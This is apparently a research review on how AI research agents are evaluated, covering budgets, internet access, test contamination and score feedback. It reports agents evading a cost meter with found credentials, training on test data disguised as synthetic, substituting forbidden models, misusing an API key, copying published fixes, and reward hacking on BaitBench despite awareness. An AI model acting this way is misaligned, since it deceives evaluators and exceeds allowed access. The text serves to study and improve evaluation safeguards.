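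GPT-6 Sol used very little of its budget. On two benchmarks, it submitted a system without completing a single test of it. OpenAI's models ended all of their runs themselves, so no timeout cut them short.

Meng and colleagues conclude that spending doesn't explain the ranking. That is true among the top four models, where DeepSeek's model beat GPT-6 Astra for less money, but the two models that spent least also scored lowest. Stopping early may have hurt them, or weaker models may run out of ideas sooner. Six models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

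The team also repeated four of the runs with a $1,000 budget. Three scores rose, two of them by less than three percentage points. In the fourth run, Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 on Terminal-Bench and scored six points lower. With one run in each condition, these differences could easily be noise. None of the four runs used the full $1,000.

An agent with a metered budget may also try to get around the meter. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found the access credentials for its own model, whose costs the evaluators billed separately. It sent requests through them and checked its balance before and after each one, confirming that the requests did not reduce it. A monitoring agent noticed, and the evaluators stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about six cents and excluded it from their results.

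The results from Meng and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues show that agents can know exactly how much of their budget they have left and still leave most of it unused. Neither group ran the same agents with the budget hidden, so these results can't show whether seeing it helped.

### Telling the agent it has more time than it does

Foster and colleagues ran the most direct test of a message about time. Their agent runs short pilot experiments to choose between candidate solutions, and it often reported its findings with much of its five minutes unused. Asking it to continue wasn't enough, because the follow-up experiments were often just small adjustments to the earlier ones.

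They made two changes. First, they told the agent it had 2,700 seconds (45 minutes) when the real budget was 300 seconds. Second, they had a separate model review the findings after each report and either propose the most useful next experiment or end the pilot.

They then removed each change in turn, using GPT-5 on pairs of solutions whose final results they already knew. When the agent was told the true time limit, it picked the better solution less often and ran fewer, shorter experiments. Removing the reviewer also lowered accuracy, but the agent then ran more experiments, each of them shorter.

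Overstating the time budget helped, though perhaps not only by making the agent more ambitious. The scaffold checks the clock only after the agent's current commands have finished. An agent that has five minutes but believes it has 45 can therefore start a ten-minute experiment and still get the result. Longer pilot experiments are more accurate, so some of the benefit may have come from running over the limit.

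Giving a false deadline would be riskier in an evaluation that cuts the agent off when time runs out, since an agent that planned for 45 minutes could have nothing to submit after five minutes. Foster and colleagues avoid this by telling the agent when time is up and letting it submit what it has. A false deadline also makes the result a poor measure of how well the agent plans under a real one.

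### Does a prompt to continue count as help?

Some prompts only keep a run from ending early. In Foster and colleagues' system, the model sometimes replies with text but no command, and the scaffold then tells it to proceed using its best judgment. Ending the run there would waste hours of work because of a missing command. AIDE's repeated requests for improvement are similar. The instructions had already told the agent to use the full 24 hours, and the requests add no information about how to win the competition.

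The objection to forcing agents to continue is that knowing when to stop is part of doing research. Kirgis and colleagues count poor awareness of time and money among their agents' failures, and a scaffold that forces the agent to continue would hide some of that failure. This is a fair reason to measure what agents do unprompted, but a weaker reason to treat that result as the limit of what the model can do, because anyone who uses the agent could add an automatic prompt with a few lines of code.

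A prompt to keep working gives an agent more help when it depends on the quality of the work. If a person asks for more only when the results are disappointing, the agent learns that its current answer isn't good enough. The rule in the PostTrainBench note avoids this because it depends only on whether time remains.

Attaching a review goes further, because the reviewer in Foster and colleagues' system chooses the next experiment, which is a large part of a researcher's job. The same advice from a person would be a hint, but this reviewer is also a language model, so the system still works without human help. Its score measures the agent and the reviewer together.

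A prompt that depends only on the clock therefore seems closer to fixing a defect than to helping, provided every agent in the comparison gets it. Evaluators could get both measurements by saving the agent's work when it first tries to stop, much as Chan and colleagues saved work every hour, and grading that copy alongside the final one. The difference between the two scores would show how much the agent gained from continuing.

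## What do internet access, packages and pretrained models add?

With an internet connection, an agent can read documentation and papers, install software packages, download datasets and pretrained models, and sometimes find the answer to the task. Researchers read, install and download things online every day, so an agent without a connection works under conditions few of them would accept. But each of these uses can also distort the evaluation's results.

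Reading documentation and papers helps an agent use unfamiliar methods, but it is a problem for an evaluation when a page describes the winning method. Kaggle winners often describe their approach online, and an agent that finds such a description only has to write the code.

Installing packages saves the agent from rewriting standard tools. PostTrainBench lets the agent add packages for its experiments, but the final model has to run with the original packages. A package can also contain the answer. If the task is to fix an old bug in a library, its current release probably includes the fix.

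Most applied machine learning starts from existing datasets and pretrained models, so an agent has good reason to download them. But a dataset may contain the test questions, and a pretrained model may already have the skill the agent was supposed to train.

When an agent looks up a finished answer during a test of research ability, evaluators can no longer tell from its score whether it could have solved the problem itself. The same behavior is often sensible at work, where an engineer who learns that someone has already fixed a bug should use the fix.

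Evaluators can't easily allow some of these uses and block others, because the same websites serve several of them. Hugging Face hosts training data, test questions, base models and finished models. GitHub hosts documentation and packages alongside solutions to old Kaggle competitions.

### Open internet in PostTrainBench

A PostTrainBench agent has ten hours on one H100 and unrestricted internet access, and it has to find or write its own training data. Rank and colleagues pair each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and these four have between 1.7 billion and about 4 billion weights. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science questions, medical conversations, creative writing and function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to another program.

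The prompt forbids the agent from training on the benchmark's questions or answers, changing the scoring script, or fine-tuning any model except the assigned one. Without the last rule, an agent could download and submit a version of the model that the developer has already trained to follow instructions.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven benchmarks, with these weights before scaling:

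$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the score of the official instruction-tuned models on benchmark $i$, and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the score of the base models. Benchmarks therefore get more weight when the official training improved scores less. Competition mathematics gets 23% of the total weight, and function calling gets 7%.

The table gives some of the scores as of March 2026, with one standard deviation where there were repeated runs.

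| System | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% ± 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% ± 2.4 |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Base models, without examples | 7.5% |

The best agent tripled the base models' score, but it finished only about five points above what those models score without training when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, which an agent can fix with simple training on well-formatted examples. They expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily this way. Getting to 50% would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on the outputs of a stronger model.

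Rank and colleagues report no offline runs, so it isn't clear how much of the agents' gain depends on the internet. An offline agent could still write some of its own training data, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in one run for the medical benchmark when it invented patients' questions about headaches and suitable replies.

Agents sometimes beat the official models on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own instruction-tuned version. The agent was training for one test while Google was training a general assistant, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. This agent also broke the rules most often on this benchmark.

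### Test data and substitute models

In the function-calling dataset on Hugging Face, the portion labeled "train" contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did not detect this and trained on test data for three of the four base models. Its 89% result presumably came from a run that followed the rules, since a run that breaks them gets the base model's score, which is close to zero on function calling.

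Other violations were harder to attribute to a mislabeled file. An agent running MiniMax M2.5 downloaded all 448 questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Several agents pasted test questions into their scripts and labeled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the function names in copied programming problems but left the logic and tests unchanged.

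Contamination can also be indirect. Opus 4.6 trained a model on a public collection of coding instructions that includes problems derived from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. A careful human engineer could make the same mistake.

Rank and colleagues counted 23 cases of contamination from five agents in the larger set of runs they audited. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. The researchers suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the leaderboard and had no violations.

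Agents substituted a model less often. After its fine-tuning attempts failed, an agent running Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and admitted this in a note in its script. Claude had done something similar in an early version of the benchmark with a simpler prompt. In a different run, Claude considered using an instruction-tuned model, but reread the instructions and went back to the base model.

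The access key for OpenAI's models led to another violation. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. After hours of failed training, it used the key to do this. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context by then.

After each run, a second agent, GPT-5.1 Codex, checks the first agent's code for violations. Its prompt describes the code as a student's work. This judge gives one verdict on test data and another on disallowed models. The first agent may look at the test questions and use them for evaluation, and it may train on similar datasets that don't overlap with the benchmark. It may not train on any part of the benchmark, even the questions with different answers. The judge's instructions also disallow cases where the overlap is unclear.

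Because the judge works from code, it could miss data that an agent prepared with an unsaved command. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may produce both false positives and false negatives.

A flagged run gets the score of the untrained base model, so the size of the penalty depends on the benchmark. On average, a flag would remove almost all of Opus 4.6's score on function calling, where it averaged 75.9% and the base models 1.5%, but only a few points on competition mathematics, where the averages were 5.0% and 1.7%.

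The penalty can also distort a benchmark's measurement of skill. Eight of the 12 flags for Opus 4.6 were on HumanEval, where it had 12 runs. If each flag belongs to a separate run, two thirds of those runs received the base model's score. Its published average of 24.7% would then mostly reflect the penalty and be a poor guide to how well it can train a model to program. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing the violation rate alongside the average score of the clean runs.

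Cutting off internet access would have stopped agents from substituting a downloaded model, but it probably would not have prevented all the training on test data. The agent runs the scoring script on its own machine, so the test questions must be there too. Kimi K2.5, for example, read the medical benchmark's evaluation files to learn which themes and grading criteria to train for.

### Bans, blocked sites and unpublished questions

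*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) lets agents browse the web, but each of the 20 papers to be replicated has a list of forbidden sites, which includes the original code and any known replications. After the run, a program searches the logs for those addresses, and a person reviews what it finds.

| Benchmark | Online restriction | Check | Result of a violation | Violations found |
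|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues) | No viewing of published solutions | A language model reads the logs; a program compares code with public notebooks | Disqualification for code that is too similar | None in the 2024 runs |
| PaperBench (Starace and colleagues) | No use of sites on the paper's list | Search of the logs, then human review | Score of zero | 10 of 646 runs |
| PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues) | No training on test data, no substitute models | A judge agent reads the code | Base model's score | 23 contamination cases and one substituted model in the larger audit |
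| Into the Unknown (Lee and colleagues) | None | None needed for published answers | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The violation counts can't show which remedy works best, because the benchmarks tested different models and checked for different violations. For instance, searching the logs for listed addresses won't catch an agent that finds a copy of the code at another address.

A written warning alone does little to stop agents from taking shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the test data, so an agent can look up part of the answer. The agents took such shortcuts in 60.2% of runs, and in 54.0% when the prompt warned them against this kind of leakage. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to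 37.8%, while four of the seven models showed no significant change.

The BaitBench shortcuts were in the supplied data, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would visit a forbidden website. An explicit ban on a named site is also less ambiguous than a warning about leakage. Relying on a prompt without checking the logs would still be unwise.

An evaluator can also cut off internet access and install everything the agent is likely to need, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Chan and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 could recite several rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset. To test whether such memories raised scores on MLE-bench, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them harder for GPT-4o to recognize. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. They also found no correlation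 between GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition and its score. This is good evidence that memorized solutions didn't help GPT-4o much, but a newer model could remember more, and an agent reusing the general strategy of a winning solution would be hard to detect.

PaperBench also tells developers to give agents the credentials they need for services such as Hugging Face, because the benchmark isn't meant to test whether an agent can open an account. This is reasonable, but the misused OpenAI key in PostTrainBench shows that each credential needs limits. A key that worked only for the scoring script would have been safer than a rule about when to use it.

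*Into the Unknown*, by Lee and colleagues, avoids the problem by asking only follow-up questions whose answers, as far as the scientists who proposed them knew, nobody had published. Agents can then search as freely as a human researcher.

Using unpublished questions is the most attractive remedy, but it takes a lot of work and the protection doesn't last. Ten scientists helped prepare just 15 tasks and made 112 edits to the task descriptions and grading criteria. Someone may publish one of the follow-ups. Lee and colleagues have also released the agents' runs and a viewer for the papers the agents wrote, so a future agent could find earlier attempts at its own task. Unpublished questions also don't prevent other kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have run experiments that never happened.

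### Does searching raise scores?

The direct way to measure the value of internet access is to run the same agent on the same research tasks with and without it. We found few such comparisons. More often, researchers compare a whole system that uses search with another that doesn't, or give an agent a prepared collection of notes.

In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that begins each Kaggle competition with a Google search. They had noticed that language models tend to propose familiar methods, such as logistic regression for a text classification task where much stronger models exist. Their agent searches for four suitable models with example code, writes a script for each and scores the scripts on validation data. It starts from the best script and tries to merge in the others until the score stops improving. It then works out which part of the code affects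 the score most and tries different versions of that part.

With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of attempts at the 22 easy competitions in MLE-bench, and AIDE in 25.8% (the standard errors were about six percentage points). Web search seems to have changed which models MLE-STAR chose. To classify images, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a design from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly used newer designs. On the image classification competitions, MLE-STAR won medals in 37% of attempts and AIDE in 26%.

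The 18-point gap can't be attributed to search alone, because the two systems differ in many other ways. MLE-STAR also combines several solutions into one, which AIDE doesn't do. Without that step, MLE-STAR's medal rate was 37.9%. It also produced a valid answer file in 95.5% of attempts, compared with 78.8% for AIDE. Among valid files, AIDE won medals with 17 of 52 (33%), and MLE-STAR without the combining step won them with 25 of 63 (40%). The remaining gap of about seven points reflects both search and MLE-STAR's more focused method of improving the code.

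A search about a Kaggle competition may also return its winning solution. To check for copying, Nam and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare their agent's code with 25 popular discussion posts, and it judged every solution sufficiently new. But the posts covered only seven of the 22 competitions. The check was also for copying and pasting from the discussion, so an agent could have taken the main idea from a post and still passed.

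*AutoMLGen* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison, using another agent on the same 22 competitions. The medal rate rose from 40.9% to 50.0% when a curated collection of machine learning knowledge was added to an otherwise unchanged baseline. That is 11 medals instead of nine, from a single attempt at each competition, so chance could easily account for the difference.

*AgenticSciML* (2025) describes a system in which several language models propose and criticize solutions with the help of 70 stored entries about methods. It compares relevant entries, no entries and randomly chosen entries on one task, approximating a function with sudden jumps. Without any entries, the system still cut its error from 0.2829 to 0.00342. Relevant entries gave the lowest error, while random ones made the result worse and could mislead the models toward unsuitable designs. The comparison used one run per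 condition on one small problem, but it suggests that retrieval helps only if the agent finds the right material.

Neither knowledge collection is a good substitute for the internet. Someone has already chosen the entries, so the agent doesn't have to sort through bad advice. The agent also can't download datasets or pretrained models from either collection, and on many tasks these may help more than anything it could read.

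### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The clearest figures on restricting access come from software engineering. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In SWE-bench Pro, agents fix real bugs from public software projects. The maintainers have since fixed these bugs, so the answers are often online.

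Cursor first had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without telling the agent which had succeeded. In 57% of the attempts, Opus had found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had found the fix in the project's git history (the record of changes to the code), which in these cases included changes made after the bug report. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

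The team then repeated the benchmark under stricter conditions. It replaced the git history with a single starting version and blocked internet access except to a list of sites that distribute packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than the number of copied answers would suggest. If it had needed every fix it looked up, it would have kept only 37% of its successes and scored about 32%. It actually scored 73.0%, so it could solve roughly three quarters of those bugs without the fix, assuming it again solved the ones it hadn't looked up. An agent that copies an answer may still be able to work it out, so counting copied answers overstates how much they inflate the score.

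Cursor changed the git history and the internet connection at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. Blocking the internet also cut off documentation, and some of the 14-point drop could come from losing that legitimate help. The small loss for Opus 4.6 suggests that documentation matters little on these tasks, at least for that model. It might matter more on research tasks, where agents often have to use unfamiliar methods.

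The audit also shows how hard it is to hide an answer completely. One agent found an online copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the correct fixes. A list of blocked addresses could easily miss such a copy. In a task about jq, a program for processing data, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the version installed on its machine. That version was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved it and went looking for the solution.

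Jain reports that agents tried to find answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. If agents have internet access, such a prompt may therefore encourage them to look for answers as well as keep them from finishing early.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a competing model and prefers its own benchmark, which it builds from private code. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and a vendor wouldn't choose to invent that result. The drops may differ in size on newer copies of the benchmark, because Cursor used versions from before the SWE-bench maintainers started removing later changes from the git history.

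To separate the two effects, Cursor would need one run with the history removed and internet access allowed, and another with the history intact and internet access blocked. To measure the value of documentation, it would also need a run in which the agent can read a saved copy but can't access the web.

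## What happens when agents see their score during the run?

Even without finding the hidden answers online, an agent can learn about them from its scores. Each score reveals a little about the answers used to compute it, so an agent that sees hundreds of scores can learn a lot. But an agent that sees no scores can't tell which of its changes helped, so evaluators have to decide how much feedback to give.

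### From no feedback to the test score

The table lists kinds of feedback from weakest to strongest.

| Feedback during the run | What the agent learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing until the run is over | An MLE-bench run without the format checker |
| Validity check | Whether the grading program will accept the file | MLE-bench's format checker |
| Score on the agent's own validation data | An estimate of quality, from labels the agent can see | AIDE on MLE-bench |
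| Score on hidden validation data | An estimate of quality, from labels the agent can't see | AIRA2 on MLE-bench |
| Test score | The number that decides the final grade | PostTrainBench's scoring script |

MLE-bench's unlimited format check is only one step above no feedback, because a file of random guesses passes if the format is correct.

Agents on MLE-bench usually have stronger feedback than this, because they can score their own solutions using the labeled training data. AIDE uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts, trains five times, each time holding back a different part for scoring, and averages the five scores. The weakness is that the model writes both the solution and the code that scores it.

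Feedback from the test data can also be more limited than a full score. A scaffold that submits every solution to the official grader and stops at the first medal receives only whether each one earned a medal, but it still uses the test answers to choose its final solution.

### Why the best score is too high

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the situation formally. An agent trains a model, asks for feedback on a validation set, uses the reply to decide what to try next, and repeats this many times. At the end it reports its best model, $\hat h$, with its validation error. The worry is the gap

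$$R(\hat h) - \hat R_{\text{val}}(\hat h)$$

where $R$ is the model's average error on new data and $\hat R_{\text{val}}$ is its error on the validation set.

This gap can open up even if the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose an agent writes 10 solutions that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 90%. A validation set is only a sample, so each measured accuracy is a little too high or too low. Let these errors be independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, which is about what 3,600 validation examples would give. The agent picks the solution with the highest measured accuracy, which is probably one that got lucky. On average, its score is too high by

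$$\text{inflation} = \sigma \cdot m_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Equally good solutions | $m_n$ | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points |
| 500 | 3.04 | 1.52 points |

The last row matches AIDE's limit of 500 candidates in the original MLE-bench runs. Inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts but in direct proportion to the noise, so a small validation set can inflate scores more than a long search does.

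The effect on the final grade depends on whether the evaluator uses fresh test data. If it does, the chosen solution should score about 90% again, so the inflation disappears and the agent gains nothing from its choice. If the grade comes from the same data, as in PostTrainBench, the published result still includes the lucky part of the score.

Validation scores are still useful because real solutions differ in quality. Suppose that the true accuracies of 100 solutions also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The solution with the best measured score will then look about 1.77 points better than average but actually be about 0.89 points better. With noiseless scores, the agent would have found a solution 1.25 points better than average. The noise therefore inflates the best score and leads the agent to choose a solution about a third of a point less accurate than the best one.

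These calculations assume that the noise in each solution's score is independent. If all solutions share the same validation examples, they will tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so some of the noise cancels out when the agent compares them. Less of it cancels if each solution gets its own random validation split.

An agent can also deliberately extract information from scores. On a task with yes-or-no answers, it could submit many files of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them. Each of the kept files matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The measured accuracy rises even though the agent has learned nothing that would help on new data. Prasad and colleagues cite an attack that used repeated scoring to climb a public leaderboard.

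### Limiting what each score reveals

Prasad and colleagues also cite two 2015 papers that analyze repeated use of the same held-out data. Both propose ways to answer many questions about the data while revealing little of it.

Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* for competition leaderboards. Entrants see a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats their previous best by more than a step size the organizers choose, such as half a point. Otherwise they see their old best score again. Someone who submits random guesses will usually see the same score each time, and so can't tell which guesses were slightly lucky. With the Ladder, the possible error in the best score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

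*The reusable holdout*, by Dwork and colleagues, applies to data analysis in general. When an analyst asks how well a model or pattern holds up, a program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added. Only these held-out answers count toward the analyst's limit, so the held-out data can be used for many questions as long as most of the analyst's ideas don't overfit.

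This protection makes the feedback less precise. If an agent found five real improvements of 0.1 points each, a Ladder with a half-point step would show no gain until the agent combined them, and by then it might have discarded some. Kaggle's limit of five submissions a day is a cruder protection, but it doesn't make each score less precise.

### Choosing by test score in AIRA-dojo

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much noisy selection hurts agents' performance in practice, using AIRA-dojo on the 22 easy MLE-bench competitions. It tested four agents that ran on the DeepSeek R1 model for 24 hours. Two were greedy: they normally kept improving whichever solution had the highest score. One of these used AIDE's original prompts. The third agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes goes back to less promising solutions.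 The fourth kept a population of solutions and sometimes combined two of them.

Normally, these agents use validation scores both to guide the search and to choose which solution to submit. The researchers compared this with two versions that had an unfair advantage. In one, the agent still used validation scores to search, but the researchers chose the final solution by its test score. In the other, test scores were used for both the search and the final choice.

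| Agent | Gain in medal rate when test scores guided both search and final choice |
|---|---|
| Tree search | 9.4 points |
| Population search | 12.4 points |
| Greedy | 15 points |
| Greedy, with AIDE's prompts | 16.6 points |

Using the test score only to choose which solution to submit raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to the paper's introduction (the detailed results give 9 to 11.6). This closed the whole gap for the tree search and the population search, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The agents had often written a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one.

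The greedy agents gained more than the other two methods from seeing test scores during the search, perhaps because they put most of their effort into the best-scoring solution so far. They can spend hours on a solution with a misleadingly high score, while the other two methods spread their attempts more widely.

The 9 to 13 points overstate what an agent could gain by choosing better, because the test set is also a finite sample. Picking the highest of many test scores favors solutions that got lucky on the test data, and MLE-bench awards medals on that same data. In the example with 100 equally good solutions, choosing by test score would add 1.25 points to the grade without improving the submission. A medal can depend on a difference that small. On the MLE-bench project page, Chan and colleagues list three of the 22 easy competitions as having crowded leaderboards, where the top score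 is very close to the median.

Toledo and colleagues also tried submitting several solutions and counting only the best. Medal rates rose by about 10 points when they submitted the three solutions with the highest validation scores. This method needs no test scores during the run, but it benefits from luck in the same way, and it gives the agent three chances at a medal.

They also tracked AIDE's progress over the 24 hours, with 20 runs per competition. The medal rate implied by its own validation scores kept rising, while the true medal rate leveled off and then fell slightly. The researchers thought overfitting might fundamentally limit such agents.

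### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

AIRA2's developers later tested that explanation. Their scoring procedure takes most of the measurement out of the agents' hands:

1. Before the search starts, the system randomly splits the labeled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for the final choice. Every run on that competition uses the same split.
2. The agents see the labels for the training data only.
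3. When an agent submits a solution, the central program runs it in a separate container and scores its predictions on the search data. The agent sees the score but not the labels.
4. These scores decide which solutions the agents develop further.
5. When time runs out, the system picks the solution with the best score on the last 10%, which has played no part in the search.
6. The official grader scores that solution on the test set, without retraining it on the 20% of the data that the agents never saw.

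Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the effect of this procedure by running AIRA2 without it. The agents chose their own validation splits, wrote their own scoring code and reported their own results, as in AIDE and AIRA-dojo. The table gives mean percentile ranks on 30 competitions, with one standard error.

| Scoring | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, with a fixed split | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
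| Reported by the agents | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |

The agents kept improving until the end with hidden scoring but gained nothing after the first day with their own scoring. The difference is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives gains of 13.0 and 18.4.

The share of runs that won gold after 24 hours hardly changed, at 32.2% with hidden scoring and 30.7% without it, but the share that won any medal fell from 57.8% to 46.5%. The agents' own scoring may have worked well enough in many runs and failed badly in others. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one such failure, in which a bug in an agent's scoring code gave every solution a perfect validation score. No later solution could beat that score, so the search made no further progress.

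The paper concludes that the "overfitting" reported in earlier work was noise in the evaluation. If the agents had been fitting their solutions to particular validation examples, choosing the final solution with the search data should have given worse results as the search went on. Instead, test performance kept improving whether the final solution was chosen with the search data or the untouched 10%, and the difference between the two was marginal. Even choosing by test score would have gained only about four more points.

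This is good evidence that AIRA2's agents didn't memorize their search data within 72 hours. Selection can still inflate scores, though. In the earlier example, the best score among equally good solutions was too high because of luck, even though none of them had memorized anything. Letting each agent choose its own split adds random variation in scores for the search to select from, and a common split removes some of it.

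The experiment also doesn't show which part of the procedure mattered most, because it removed the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate data for the final choice all at once. The separate data seems to have mattered least. A fixed split with working scoring code might have produced most of the gain even if the agents could see the labels. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more compute.

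In the Pro² Agent system, Chen and colleagues also keep the validation labels on a separate grading service so that the agent can't read the answers or change its own score.

### Shortcuts in BaitBench

Hiding the labels doesn't help if the validation data rewards the wrong solution. Prasad and colleagues built BaitBench to see what agents do in that situation. Each task has training data, a public test set and a second test set the agent never sees. The agent edits a solution file and runs a scoring program on the public test set as often as it likes. The public test file includes the correct answers, but the instructions allow the agent to use them only through the scoring program.

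The researchers planted a different shortcut in each of three tasks. The first is the task with the same users or devices in the training data and the public test set, where the value to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 measurements, $\beta$ holds their weights, and $b_e$ is an amount specific to user $e$ and unrelated to the measurements. A general model can learn the first term. An agent that takes the shortcut also averages each user's known values to recover $b_e$, which makes its public score much better. The second test set contains only new users, so the shortcut fails there.

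In the second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer, so the agent can copy that answer. In the third task, the answers are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn, and an honest agent should report that it can't do better than 50%.

The third task comes closest to a pure test of repeated scoring. In its smallest version, the public test set has 20 rows, and the best of 100 files of random guesses would get about 77% of them right. In the largest version, with 20,000 rows, the best file would get about 50.9% right.

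Across all runs, two language model judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

| Task | Solutions judged as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Same users in training and test data | 82.5% |
| Near-copies of test rows | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | 16.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate is misleading because Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. Its rate in the other runs was 46.8%.

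The low rate on coin flips is encouraging, but the agents still often read the hidden labels for the public test set and used them to compare models. The judges were told not to count this as reward hacking if the submitted solution performed at about chance on the second test set. The two judges also disagreed most on this task, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%.

The first task's 82.5% is harder to interpret. Half of the runs had no warning about shortcuts, and the instructions told the agent to get the lowest error. Using customers' past behavior to predict their future behavior is normal practice if the same customers will come back. Without a warning, an agent had no way to know that the second test set would contain only new users. The judges' definition also covered ordinary optimization that ended up pursuing the wrong goal, so the rate does not measure deliberate cheating alone.

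Still, the agents often knew that something was wrong. Another language model read the runs that both judges had flagged and, for six of the seven agents, found signs of this awareness in at least 88% of them. In 34.7% of its flagged runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its method was valid but submitted the result anyway. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't lower the rate, which was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

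A live score doesn't always lead to cheating. In preliminary experiments, Prasad and colleagues tried five agents on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project in which an agent repeatedly edits a script that trains a language model from scratch. They found no clear cheating, even when they set impossible targets or told the agent that a funding demonstration depended on the result. When they ran PostTrainBench without its rules against specific kinds of cheating, Claude cheated in four of five runs. They credit autoresearch's stricter procedure and clearer instructions for the difference, but autoresearch may also have had fewer easy shortcuts, and these were only a few runs on very different tasks.

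### The leaderboard rule on test-set feedback

Chen and colleagues report in a note to their results table that the official MLE-bench leaderboard leaves out agents that used feedback from the test set, and they follow the same rule.

The wording of the rule appears in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), a public request to add a result to the leaderboard. Under the heading "Leaderboard Submission Disclosure", the developer declares that the scaffold doesn't show the agent any signals derived from the held-out test set during its runs. This looks like standard text for all entrants. The word "signals" would seem to cover a yes-or-no answer about a medal as well as a score.

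The maintainers were less strict at first. In an early 2026 version of the project page, Chan and colleagues kept such agents on the main leaderboard and marked them in a column called "Known Leakage". The two marked entries were Disarray, which led the table with medals in 77.8% of attempts, and LoongFlow, with 62.7%. By May 2026, according to warlockee, Disarray was in an additional table, disqualified for test-set feedback.

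The rule affects which agent ranks first. Pro² Agent has the highest medal rate in the table by Chen and colleagues, 76.0% with a 48-hour limit, but it would rank second if the table included Disarray, which had only 24 hours. Nobody seems to have published a Disarray result without test-set feedback, so it isn't clear how much the feedback helped.

The AIRA-dojo experiment, in which access to test scores added 9 to 17 points, shows why the rule exists, but the rule is hard to enforce. The early 2026 page marked an agent and took it off the main board only when its developers said that it used leaked labels. Because 12 of the 26 entries had no public source code, a team could use leaked labels and stay on the main board by not disclosing it.

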